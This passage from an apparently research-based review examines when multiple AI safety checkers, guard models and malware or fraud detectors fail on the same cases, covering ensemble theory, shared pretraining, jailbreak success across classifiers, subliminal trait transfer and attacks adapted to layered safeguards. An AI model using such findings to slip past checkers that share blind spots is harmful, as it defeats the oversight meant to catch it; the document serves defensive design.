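The first term on the right is the expected rate of double misses if misses were unrelated. The variance adds to that rate unless every case is equally hard, in which case it is zero. In the earlier example, where only half of the cases were hard, the variance was 0.01, enough to double the rate. Even teams that work entirely separately therefore cannot bring the rate below the first term.

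Littlewood and Miller's 1989 model allows the teams to use different methods, so that a case has one difficulty for method A and another for method B. The rate of double misses becomes

average of (hA · hB) = (average of hA) · (average of hB) + covariance of hA and hB

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. Suppose half of all attacks disguise their wording and half spread a request over several messages. Method A misses 18% of the disguised attacks and 2% of the spread-out ones, and method B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If one checker is built by each method, both will miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of attacks. If two checkers are built separately by method A, both will miss 1.64%. Two checkers whose misses were unrelated would both miss 1%, which is more than the mixed pair and less than the matched pair.

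Mixing methods never does worse than the average of the two matched pairs. The difference is half the average of (hA − hB)², which cannot be negative. But as with Krogh and Vedelsby's result, a mixed pair can still do worse than the better matched pair. If method A missed 2% of every kind of attack and method B missed 20%, two separate A checkers would both miss 0.04% of attacks, while an A checker and a B checker would both miss 0.4%.

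The model also doesn't help find methods that complement each other. Two methods may look very different and still do poorly on the same cases. For example, Ron and colleagues' coding agents wrote in different programming languages but failed on the same inputs.

### Several models from one dataset

Developers often have only one dataset to learn from. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a learner can still use it to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail. One of their examples of joint failure is a loan applicant whom every bank rejects, but joint failure also lets an attack past a series of checkers.

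Some failures come from gaps in the training data. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare type, and a training set contains 1,000 random cases. The chance that it includes none of that type is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, models trained on the set have no evidence from which to learn to recognise the type, however many models there are. With 5,000 cases, the chance drops to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure on a given case to γ requires multiplying the usual amount of training data by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Within the range of group sizes that the proof covers, training more models cannot replace this extra data.

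Other failures come from chance within the training process, such as a network's random starting values, and here rerunning the training on the same data can help. The proof assumes a particular kind of stability. If a developer fixes the random choices and draws a new dataset, the prediction on a given case must stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let *q*, which must be below one half, be the chance that a single run gets the case wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset, the chance that all *k* runs get it wrong is at most

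(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If *q* is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, three runs all fail together at most 2.7% of the time. But learners this stable need a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on a separate share of the data instead, unless the developer wants stability for its own sake.

Cohen and colleagues also consider models that developers fine-tune from the same pretrained model, and reach an inequality of the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's, with pretrained models in place of cases. Suppose checkers miss a certain attack 18% of the time if they start from one half of the available foundation models and 2% if they start from the other half. Two checkers that share a randomly chosen foundation model will both miss the attack 1.64% of the time on average, compared with 1% if each starts from its own random choice. If the shared model has a blind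 spot, fine-tuning it again will not generally remove it. The theorems are about yes-or-no classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested them on language models, but they give a reason to look at what checkers have in common before considering how many there are.

### Training strong models to disagree

If disagreement is valuable, a developer could reward models for it during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried this with image classifiers. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks, with an extra term in the training objective that encouraged or discouraged different predictions. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled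 photographs, the strongest push towards disagreement lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. When disagreement was discouraged, 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well as before or better.

Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that large networks already classify most images correctly and confidently. Making the networks differ only on images they would otherwise get wrong would require knowing in advance which images those are. In practice, training for diversity also creates disagreement on images that every network would have classified correctly, so at least one network must become less confident or switch to a wrong answer. Small networks make more mistakes, so they have more to gain from reducing the mistakes they share. Large networks that predict numbers can benefit too, since one network's overestimate can offset another's underestimate.

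Krogh and Vedelsby had found a milder form of this trade-off. To make five networks differ, they trained each on 160 of 200 examples, leaving out a different 40 for each. The group did no better than when every network was trained on all 200, and in other set-ups leaving examples out could help or hurt.

A group can gain some disagreement without losing accuracy, because equally good models with different designs already differ. From a pool of 304 separately trained networks, Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 groups of four. Among groups whose members were equally accurate, those with mixed architectures generally did slightly better than those with four networks of the same architecture. But the best groups consisted of the strongest networks, even though their predictions were nearly identical. This was also true on images that differed from the training data.

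These results are evidence against accepting weaker members for variety when the goal is average accuracy. They are less informative about defenders whose models learned from different material. In their review of earlier work, Abe and colleagues found significant gains from encouraging diversity only for small networks or where researchers had brought in other training data. A defence must also handle the cases an attacker will look for, which can be a tiny part of the average. Language models add further differences in training, and the results so far are mixed. Kohli's best judge did about as well as the whole panel, while Nogueira and colleagues got more from voting among different models than from repeated attempts by one.

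### When adding a member helps

For predictions that a group averages, the condition is exact. Let *s₁* be the typical error of the existing model or group (the square root of its mean squared error), *s₂* that of the candidate, and *r* the correlation between their errors, counting any bias they share. Giving the candidate a small weight reduces the error if

r < s₁ / s₂

A candidate whose typical error is 25% larger helps if *r* is below 0.8, and one whose error is twice as large helps only if *r* is below 0.5. If the two models must be weighted equally, these limits fall to about 0.58 and −0.25. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can be so poor, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

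In a three-way majority vote on a yes-or-no question, the third model decides the result only when the first two disagree. The panel therefore beats its best member only if the third model is right more often than the best member on those disputed cases. Suppose the best model is right on 90 cases out of 100 and the second model on 80. If they disagree on 18 cases, the best model is right on 14 of them, so the third model must be right on at least 15 for the panel to do better. Disputed cases are likely to be harder than most, so a third model with good overall accuracy may well get fewer than 15 right.

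If any checker can block on its own, adding another cannot increase the number of misses, although it may add false alarms. Its contribution is the share of harmful cases that it catches and all the others miss, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that share. Suppose the existing checker misses 10% of attacks. Adding a strong checker that misses 8%, all among those same attacks, would reduce the combined misses to 8%. Adding a much weaker one that misses 30%, independently of the first, would reduce them to 3%.

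## Which differences between models make them fail on different cases?

Models fail on different cases mainly when developers pretrain them separately. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times takes much less compute, but the resulting models still fail on most of the cases the original did. In image recognition, mistakes overlapped least when the models had also learned from different data with different training objectives. Researchers have tested few of these differences on the largest language models.

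### Fine-tuning the same model again

A developer who already has a suitable model can get a second one with little extra work by fine-tuning it again with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the training examples. The two versions will usually score about the same but can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new cases of the kind they trained on. These models may have learned different rules that give the same answers on such cases but different answers elsewhere. The usual test doesn't distinguish between them, so which one the developer gets is a matter of chance. D'Amour and colleagues changed only details such as the seed and found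 evidence of this in every application they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging and predictions from health records.

Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious marks. Training on such images pushes every copy of a model toward the same rule. A new random seed can therefore change the mistakes that arise by chance from underspecification, but is unlikely to change those learned from the data.

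Both kinds of mistake appear in an experiment from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a small language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences that contain the same words but mean different things. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this one, the worst copy got none right and the best got 66%.

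The copies were much more alike on the standard test. All 100 got the same 526 of its 9,815 examples wrong, about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. Some of those examples have doubtful labels, but others require counting or knowledge of the world, and the 99 extra copies did not help with those. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples. Since the copies were 84% accurate, when one was wrong, another was also wrong at least 78% of the time. The error correlation was therefore at least 0.74, well above the 0.39 that Kohli found among AI judges.

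BERT is far smaller than today's models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found that the fine-tuning seed changes a model's answers to individual questions as well as its overall score. But neither study compared the effects of new fine-tuning and new pretraining.

### Pretraining again from the start

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 language models of one billion parameters each in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 versions of a dataset, then made two safety-trained copies of each model, using the same safety training with different seeds. They measured how often each copy failed to refuse about 3,200 harmful requests that people had worded to get past safety training.

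| What two models have in common | Correlation between their failure rates | If one model fails on a request at least 9 times in 10, chance that the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| Same pretraining data, separate runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Different pretraining data, separate runs | 0.779 | 59% |

Repeating the safety training barely changed which requests a model failed on. A new pretraining run made a clear difference even with the same data, and also changing the data added little. Part of the remaining correlation arises because some requests are hard for every model to refuse. On a subset of the requests, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effects of each request's subject and wording. The gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that did not then grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

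They also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. Tiny differences in how the processors carried out the arithmetic produced a model that failed on noticeably different requests. The models from this seed correlated at 0.844 across runs, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to that for a shared one. A developer who wants this kind of difference therefore has to do a new pretraining run. According to figures that Chang and colleagues cite, one run of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, and frontier models take far more.

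A separate training run can look like a duplicate by other measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found that, apart from a few outliers, training went much the same way whatever the random seed. Similar training progress and average scores therefore do not show that two models fail on the same cases.

### Why copies keep the blind spots of their base model

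Most of the difference between two runs depends on choices made early in training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, copied small, partly trained language models at various points and continued training each copy on the remaining text in a different order. They measured the spread among the copies, here meaning how much better their combined predictions of the next piece of text were than the average copy's. Compared with completely separate runs, the copies lost roughly this share of the spread:

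0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

Here *b* is the amount of training the copies shared and *T* is the total. Copies that shared only the first 1% of training lost 11% of the spread, and those that shared the first half lost 63%. The formula predicts a loss of about 82% for copies that share the first 90%.

Fine-tuning starts even later, after pretraining has largely determined which patterns a model detects, and it uses comparatively few examples. If the base model cannot distinguish two kinds of request, and the fine-tuning examples do not train it to, a different random seed will not produce a model that can.

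LoRA, the common fine-tuning method that needs the least compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that LoRA copies had between a quarter and half as much spread as copies that started from the same point and updated all their weights. They also tried rewarding copies for disagreeing, which increased the spread but made the individual copies worse, largely cancelling the benefit. Abe and colleagues had found much the same with large image classifiers.

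Fine-tuning on different data does not remove the base model's influence either. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own dataset and on the other's, three times with different seeds. It then tested them for 32 human-like biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The models' bias scores grouped more clearly by base model than by fine-tuning data. These tests used LoRA, which may have limited how far fine-tuning could change the models, but the same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by others.

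Two security companies could therefore fine-tune the same open-weight model on their own private examples and still sell filters with many of the same weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues' theorems also suggest this.

### Different data and a different objective

In the widest comparison of training methods, *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image-recognition models. They paired a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one model in each pair got right. This number was lowest when the second model was ResNet-50 retrained from new starting weights. It rose as they changed, in turn, the training settings, the architecture, the training objective and the dataset.

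ResNet-50, trained on photographs that people had sorted into categories, classified 76.5% of the test images correctly. ALIGN, trained to match images from the web with their accompanying text, scored 75.5%. Together they scored 83.4%, which cut ResNet-50's error rate by 29%. When models were trained this differently, each tended to be more confident on the images that it alone got right, so combining their predictions often gave the correct answer. CLIP, trained in a similar way to ALIGN, was better than ResNet-50 at recognising man-made things but worse with nature.

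Adding even much weaker models could help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9% accurate and reached as much as 86.7% by adding only models that were at most 77.4% accurate. Abe and colleagues got their best results from groups of the strongest networks, but those networks had less varied training. A weaker model seems worth including only if its training was very different from the others'.

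The most unusual models in the study differed from ResNet-50 in both data and objective, so the results do not show which mattered more. The results also seem to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that new data added little to the effect of a new pretraining run. But the 25 datasets in Chang and colleagues' study were all collections of text for the same purpose, and some differed only in how they were filtered or mixed. Changing the filter on a collection of web pages is a much smaller change than replacing labelled photographs with captioned ones. The models in that study also shared an architecture, an objective and their safety training.

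The choice of dataset still accounted for about half of the variation in the models' average failure rates, but it had little influence on which requests they failed on. Better data may therefore give a defender a stronger checker without giving it a very different one.

Most leading language models are more like those in Chang and colleagues' study than like ResNet-50 and ALIGN. Their developers train them to predict the next word in large, overlapping collections of text and then to follow instructions. This may be why Kim and colleagues found that using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly.

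### Do models become more alike as they grow?

Differences in training may also matter less as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on the same internal representation of the world, whatever their data or design. It gives three reasons: a model that must handle many tasks has fewer workable solutions available, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Researchers may add to the effect by preferring similar designs. Huh and colleagues say the argument may not apply to systems built for one narrow purpose.

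Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by giving both models the same items and listing each item's nearest neighbours in each model, the other items that the model represents most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with image models when the items were pictures with captions. But the highest score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

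*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since found problems with these measurements. Some common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items and repeated the whole comparison to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. After they corrected for this, the evidence of overall convergence largely disappeared. The networks still represented the same items as neighbours, but not at matching distances.

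*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the neighbour score between text and images falls as more items are compared. The models agree well on broad categories, but less on which items within a category are most alike. Among recent language models, better reasoning also no longer comes with a closer match to image models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that the original trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But text and image models are still much less alike than two models of the same kind.

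Most of the doubt in this dispute concerns whether language models resemble image models, which makes it less reassuring for a defender who screens text and will usually be choosing between language models. But similar representations do not prove that two models make the same mistakes. The models could group requests in the same way and still draw the line between safe and harmful in different places. And if models are converging on an accurate picture of the world, many of the answers they come to share will be correct.

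Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured more directly how disagreement between models changes with size, though only for text prediction. Across several families of language models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 17–37%. The error that remained after combining the models fell faster, by 32–53%. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the models' total error, which would make combining them more worthwhile as they grow.

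This seems to contradict Goel and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged over all the text, most of it routine, while Goel and colleagues looked at exam answers from different developers' models. The estimate of the remaining error also depends on how predictable text could ever be, which nobody knows exactly. Despite the trend, most groups at the sizes tested still predicted text less well than one larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that groups of separately trained models could do better than a single model when training text was scarce but computing power was not.

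### Another architecture

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on any earlier word in a text. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each new word. Adopting a state-space model means pretraining it from scratch, which costs at least as much as pretraining a new transformer.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. They first asked the largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, 200 obscure factual questions. Each model got only three right, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182 questions. That overlap is about what chance would produce if their errors were unrelated, because Pythia gave 187 wrong answers in total and Mamba gave 195. The questions were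 too hard to show whether architecture affects which facts a model gets wrong.

In a second test, the researchers hid a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a passage of true ones and then asked the models about it. Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. The prompts instructed the models to answer only from the text, so they were partly following instructions when they repeated it. In the next three smaller pairs, the transformer also repeated more falsehoods, but the gap varied widely.

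Pairing Mamba with Pythia to guard against false or malicious text in retrieved documents would have caught only six more cases than using Mamba alone. Both models repeated the same falsehood in 560 cases, which were almost all of Mamba's failures. In this test, Mamba's different architecture was mostly better at resisting the false text, and seldom failed where Pythia, a transformer, succeeded.

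Other evidence also suggests that shared data can outweigh a difference in design. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) followed transformers and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, through pretraining. Three things explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how well its meaning fits the context. However, average predictions are a poor guide to rare attacks. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that changing the architecture made image classifiers differ more than changing the settings did, but less than changing the objective did. None of these studies tested a large, deployed model on defensive work.

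### Older generations kept in service

An old model needs no new training, so keeping it in service costs only the hardware and upkeep. But the evidence that this would help is weaker than the evidence for any other source of difference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired models of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The spread of the paired models shrank with size about as slowly as that of models from a single generation. These tests measured how well the models predicted text, so they do not show whether the older model would catch attacks that the newer one missed.

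Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which accurate image classifiers rarely made mistakes that less accurate ones with similar training avoided. A developer's old model may likewise avoid few of its new model's mistakes, unless the developer substantially changed its data or methods between the two.

An older model is safe from text that attackers planted on the web after its training ended, in order to get it into the training data of newer models. For the same reason, it was not trained on attacks invented after that date.

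### What makes separate models alike

A defender's separately trained models may still have much in common. Spiro suggests three possible reasons why models from different companies made such similar forecasts: they learned from much of the same web text, their developers fine-tuned them on similar human judgments, and they are all transformers. The forecasting data could not separate these causes.

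*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that training data increasingly comes from other models, both because developers generate it deliberately and because the web contains more and more model-written text. Distillation can also replace a varied group of models with a single one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers trained one small model on the outputs of a group and kept 83% of the group's gain in accuracy. The small model took less compute to run, but it left them relying on one model instead of several.

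Some distillation between developers is public. Some of the fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models that Itzhak and colleagues examined were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released small models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. That month, OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If OpenAI was right, a checker based on one of those Llama models could have inherited habits from Meta's, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models.

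A trait can pass from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call this subliminal learning. As *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes, the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls, then use the rest to fine-tune a "student" that starts from the same base model. For comparison, they train another student on numbers from a model that wasn't told it loves owls. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl-loving teacher's student often came to prefer owls too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also become more common, so a teacher's liking for one colour may shift a student towards a similar one.

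*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or already behaved alike. This gives defenders another reason to use checkers with different base models. If two checkers share a base model, a fault in one could spread to the other through data that a human reviewer would consider harmless. Different base models seem to prevent this, but a student can still copy visible mistakes from its teacher's answers through ordinary distillation. A buyer can ask a supplier which base model a checker uses, but finding out whose outputs that base model learned from is harder. A developer that trains on text from the web may not know.

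## Can narrow specialist systems catch what large general models miss?

Specialist systems can catch attacks that general language models miss, but few studies measure how often this happens. In tests on malware, network intrusions and fraud, specialist systems have usually been more accurate than general models. How much they differ from a general model depends on how they were built. A detector trained only on malware shares no pretraining with a chatbot, but most published filters for harmful text are fine-tuned general language models.

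Defenders use three main kinds of specialist:

- Classical machine learning works from features, which are measurements that experts chose in advance, such as a file's size. Many malware detectors of this kind are large sets of decision trees. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026) describes earlier detectors for 5G networks that learned only from harmless traffic and so needed no examples of attacks.
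- Small neural networks learn their own features from data for one task. MalConv2, for example, reads the raw bytes of a program.
- Safety classifiers start as foundation models, which developers fine-tune to label text as safe or harmful.

### How a set of decision trees reaches a verdict

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a typical malware detector on 2.6 million files. It judges a file in five steps:

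1. A program reads the file without running it and turns it into 2,568 numbers. They describe such things as its size, how random its bytes look, its digital signature and whether it contains any of 76 telling pieces of text.
2. The first tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these numbers, for instance whether the file is signed and then whether its bytes look unusually random. The results lead to one of up to 64 end points, each with a score that is positive if it points to malware and negative if it points to a harmless file.
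3. Another 499 trees do the same. In training, each new tree learned to correct the errors that the earlier ones had left.
4. The detector adds up the 500 scores and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90.
5. It flags the file if the probability is above a threshold, which the operator might set so that 1% of harmless files exceed it.

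With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 94.5% of the malware in a test set collected after its training data.

The detector uses no language model, but its training labels still depend on other antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none flagged it when it was scanned again at least 30 days after it first appeared. Any malware that every product still missed would have entered the training data as harmless.

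### Most safety classifiers are adapted general models

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, tested 18 classifiers, 14 of which were built on models from just two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Base family | Safety classifiers | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3Guard, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba); PolyGuard (Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2) | 8 |
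| Llama | Llama Guard 1 to 4 (Meta); NemotronGuard (NVIDIA) | 6 |
| Gemma | ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 |
| Mistral | WildGuard (Ai2) | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 1 |

A buyer who pairs the larger Llama Guard 3 with NVIDIA's NemotronGuard gets models from two suppliers, but both are built on Llama 3.1. Chang and colleagues found that copies of one pretrained model failed on much the same requests. Those copies also had the same safety training, so two classifiers fine-tuned on different data may well differ more in which requests they fail on.

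Some classifiers are also built from other models, so even a small one may reproduce a large model's judgements. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), NVIDIA fine-tuned its Aegis classifiers from Llama Guard, and another classifier started from Llama 2 and was trained on labels from GPT-4. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for models small enough to run without a graphics processor.

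A filter can also share its base model with the chatbot it protects, as Qwen3Guard does with Qwen3. *TRACE* gives no clear evidence that such filters do worse on text from models that share their base. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored about the same on text from Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. ShieldGemma did worse on text from Gemma, but so did Llama Guard 2, which is not built on Gemma.

A classifier depends most closely on the model it protects when it reads that model's internal activity, a design that *PGuard* (2026) calls a native guardrail. If the model represents a disguised harmful request much as it represents a harmless one, the classifier has little information to tell them apart. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around one model. A classifier that read the model's middle layer separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless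 ones well, but blocked none of the requests that an attacker had adapted to it. A separate guard model cut the success rate of the same type of attack from 74% to 3%, though a second type got past it 19% of the time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether the same harmful requests succeeded against different safeguards. For every pair of safeguards, the overlap matched, within measurement error, the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of this overlap arose because some requests were easier to get through than others.

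### Specialists against language models

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) compared two language models of eight billion parameters with a simple statistical model that used facts extracted from Windows files. The language models also received parts of each program's code. They answered 32 questions about what the program could do, and a set of decision trees turned the answers into a verdict. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) compared decision trees with GPT and Gemini models. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained decision trees and RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from another.

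| Task | System | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | Statistical model | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| | Qwen3-8B, from its answers | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| | Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model, from its answers | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| | Classifier reading Qwen3-8B's internal activity | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Android malware | Decision trees | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| | GPT | 20.2% | 16.8% |
| | GPT with retrieval | 2.7% | 2.4% |
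| | Gemini | 18.6% | 14.1% |
| Intrusions on an unfamiliar network | Decision trees | 12.9% | 27.5% |
| | RoBERTa | 12.9% | 77.6% |

The specialists beat every language model that answered without outside help. GPT almost caught up when it used retrieval, which adds relevant stored material to the prompt. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in fraud detection, where language models did badly until researchers showed them comparable past cases. Most of the language models in these tests are small or date from 2025, so the gap may be narrower for today's best models.

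*From Flows to Words* (2025) suggests why narrow specialist systems and large general models might miss different attacks. In its intrusion tests, the language model relied on a few explicit warning signs, while decision trees combined many weak signals.

The classifier that read Qwen3-8B's internal activity did far better than the model's own answers, so that activity contained evidence missing from the answers. Two detectors that share a base model can also miss different files if they use the model differently. Basciano and colleagues built one detector on Qwen3-8B's answers to the 32 questions and another on its internal activity. After they padded the descriptions of 111 malicious files with harmless material, at least one detector caught 83% of the files, but only 44% were caught by both, so about 39% were caught by just one.

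In Atif and Ali's experiments, the better choice of system depended heavily on the test. Decision trees and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on the network they had been trained on, and the trees were about 5,800 times faster. But RoBERTa did better when the researchers altered the attacks to resemble normal traffic. At the setting where the trees did worst, they missed 55% of attacks, while RoBERTa's published score implies that it missed about 6%. This means that only RoBERTa caught at least 49% of the attacks. Both systems kept their false-alarm rates below 1%, so RoBERTa was not simply flagging everything.

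### Counting the cases that only one side catches

In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) compared decision trees with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 3,753 artificial bank transactions, and directly counted how many cases of money laundering the decision trees caught that the general model missed.

| Which system was right | Illicit transactions | Legitimate transactions |
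|---|---|---|
| Both | 652 | 311 |
| Only the decision trees | 59 | 2,064 |
| Only GPT-OSS-120B | 410 | 23 |
| Neither | 130 | 104 |

GPT-OSS-120B caught 410 (76%) of the 540 illicit transactions that the trees missed. This is not strong evidence for using both, because the model also flagged 87% of the legitimate transactions. Flagging 87% of all transactions at random would have caught about 470 of the 540. In a further test, the researchers sent a selected group of cases to a language model and left the rest to the trees. Marking every case in that group as illicit, without using a language model, worked just as well.

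The test also put the language model at a disadvantage, because the prompts did not mark which transaction to judge and sometimes omitted it. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what a well-prompted model could add, but they show that a defender has to count false alarms as well as extra catches.

Specialists share mistakes with each other too. *Malformer* (2026) compared two malware-detection networks. Both were wrong on 0.67% of files, about 17 times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated, an error correlation of about 0.32. The Malformer network alone was wrong on another 1.04%, so always picking the right verdict when the two disagreed would have raised its accuracy from 98.3% to about 99.3%. The best method the researchers tried reached 98.45%.

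In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain by giving small code models different views of the same program. Some read the source code, some a tree of its grammatical structure, and others a map of the order in which its instructions can run. Each view worked better for some types of flaw than for others, and the choice of view mattered more than the choice of model. Combining the views raised F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, from 73% to 78%.

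### Where specialists fail

A specialist learns only from its training examples, and good ones are scarce. Of the 6,787 malware families in *EMBER2024*, 3,124 had five files or fewer. Labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of its safety classifier and attributed 19.4% to mistakes in the benchmarks. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, in an attempt to reduce false alarms, halved their number. But the share of harmful responses that the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

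Training data can also contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In one of Atif and Ali's datasets, the attacks and the normal traffic came from different machines, so a model could tell them apart using a counter that reflects the sender's operating system. After the researchers removed this counter, the trees were still almost perfect on that network but missed 97% of attacks on the other one. Removing seven more suspect features cut the miss rate to 13% and barely changed the result on the first network, so testing there alone would not have exposed the problem.

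Even then, trees trained on the second network missed 96% of attacks on the first. This may be because most attacks on the second network were floods of traffic or repeated login attempts, while those on the first were quieter. A detector that has learned to recognise only floods will miss a single targeted probe. An anomaly detector might detect the probe, but it would also flag unusual activity that is harmless.

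New types of malware cause similar trouble. Joyce and colleagues mainly measured average precision, which is roughly the share of alerts that are genuine, averaged across all possible thresholds. Average precision was 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.90 on malware families absent from the training data, and 0.57 on malware that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. Malicious files were rarer in the last two tests, which lowers average precision. But they were rarest in the test on new families, so rarity cannot explain why the score was lowest on the evasive malware.

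Detectors do not always get steadily worse over time. Basciano and colleagues found no clear decline in performance over nine months of newer malware. But on malware from a different collection, detection rates fell from 88% to 66% for their simple statistical model and from 91% to 52% for the classifier built on Qwen3-8B. That collection was older than the training data, so the drop reflects the change of source more than new attacker tactics.

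### When harmful cases are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if almost everything it checks is harmless. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a million cases:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them;
- 999,900 are safe, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are genuine. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be genuine.

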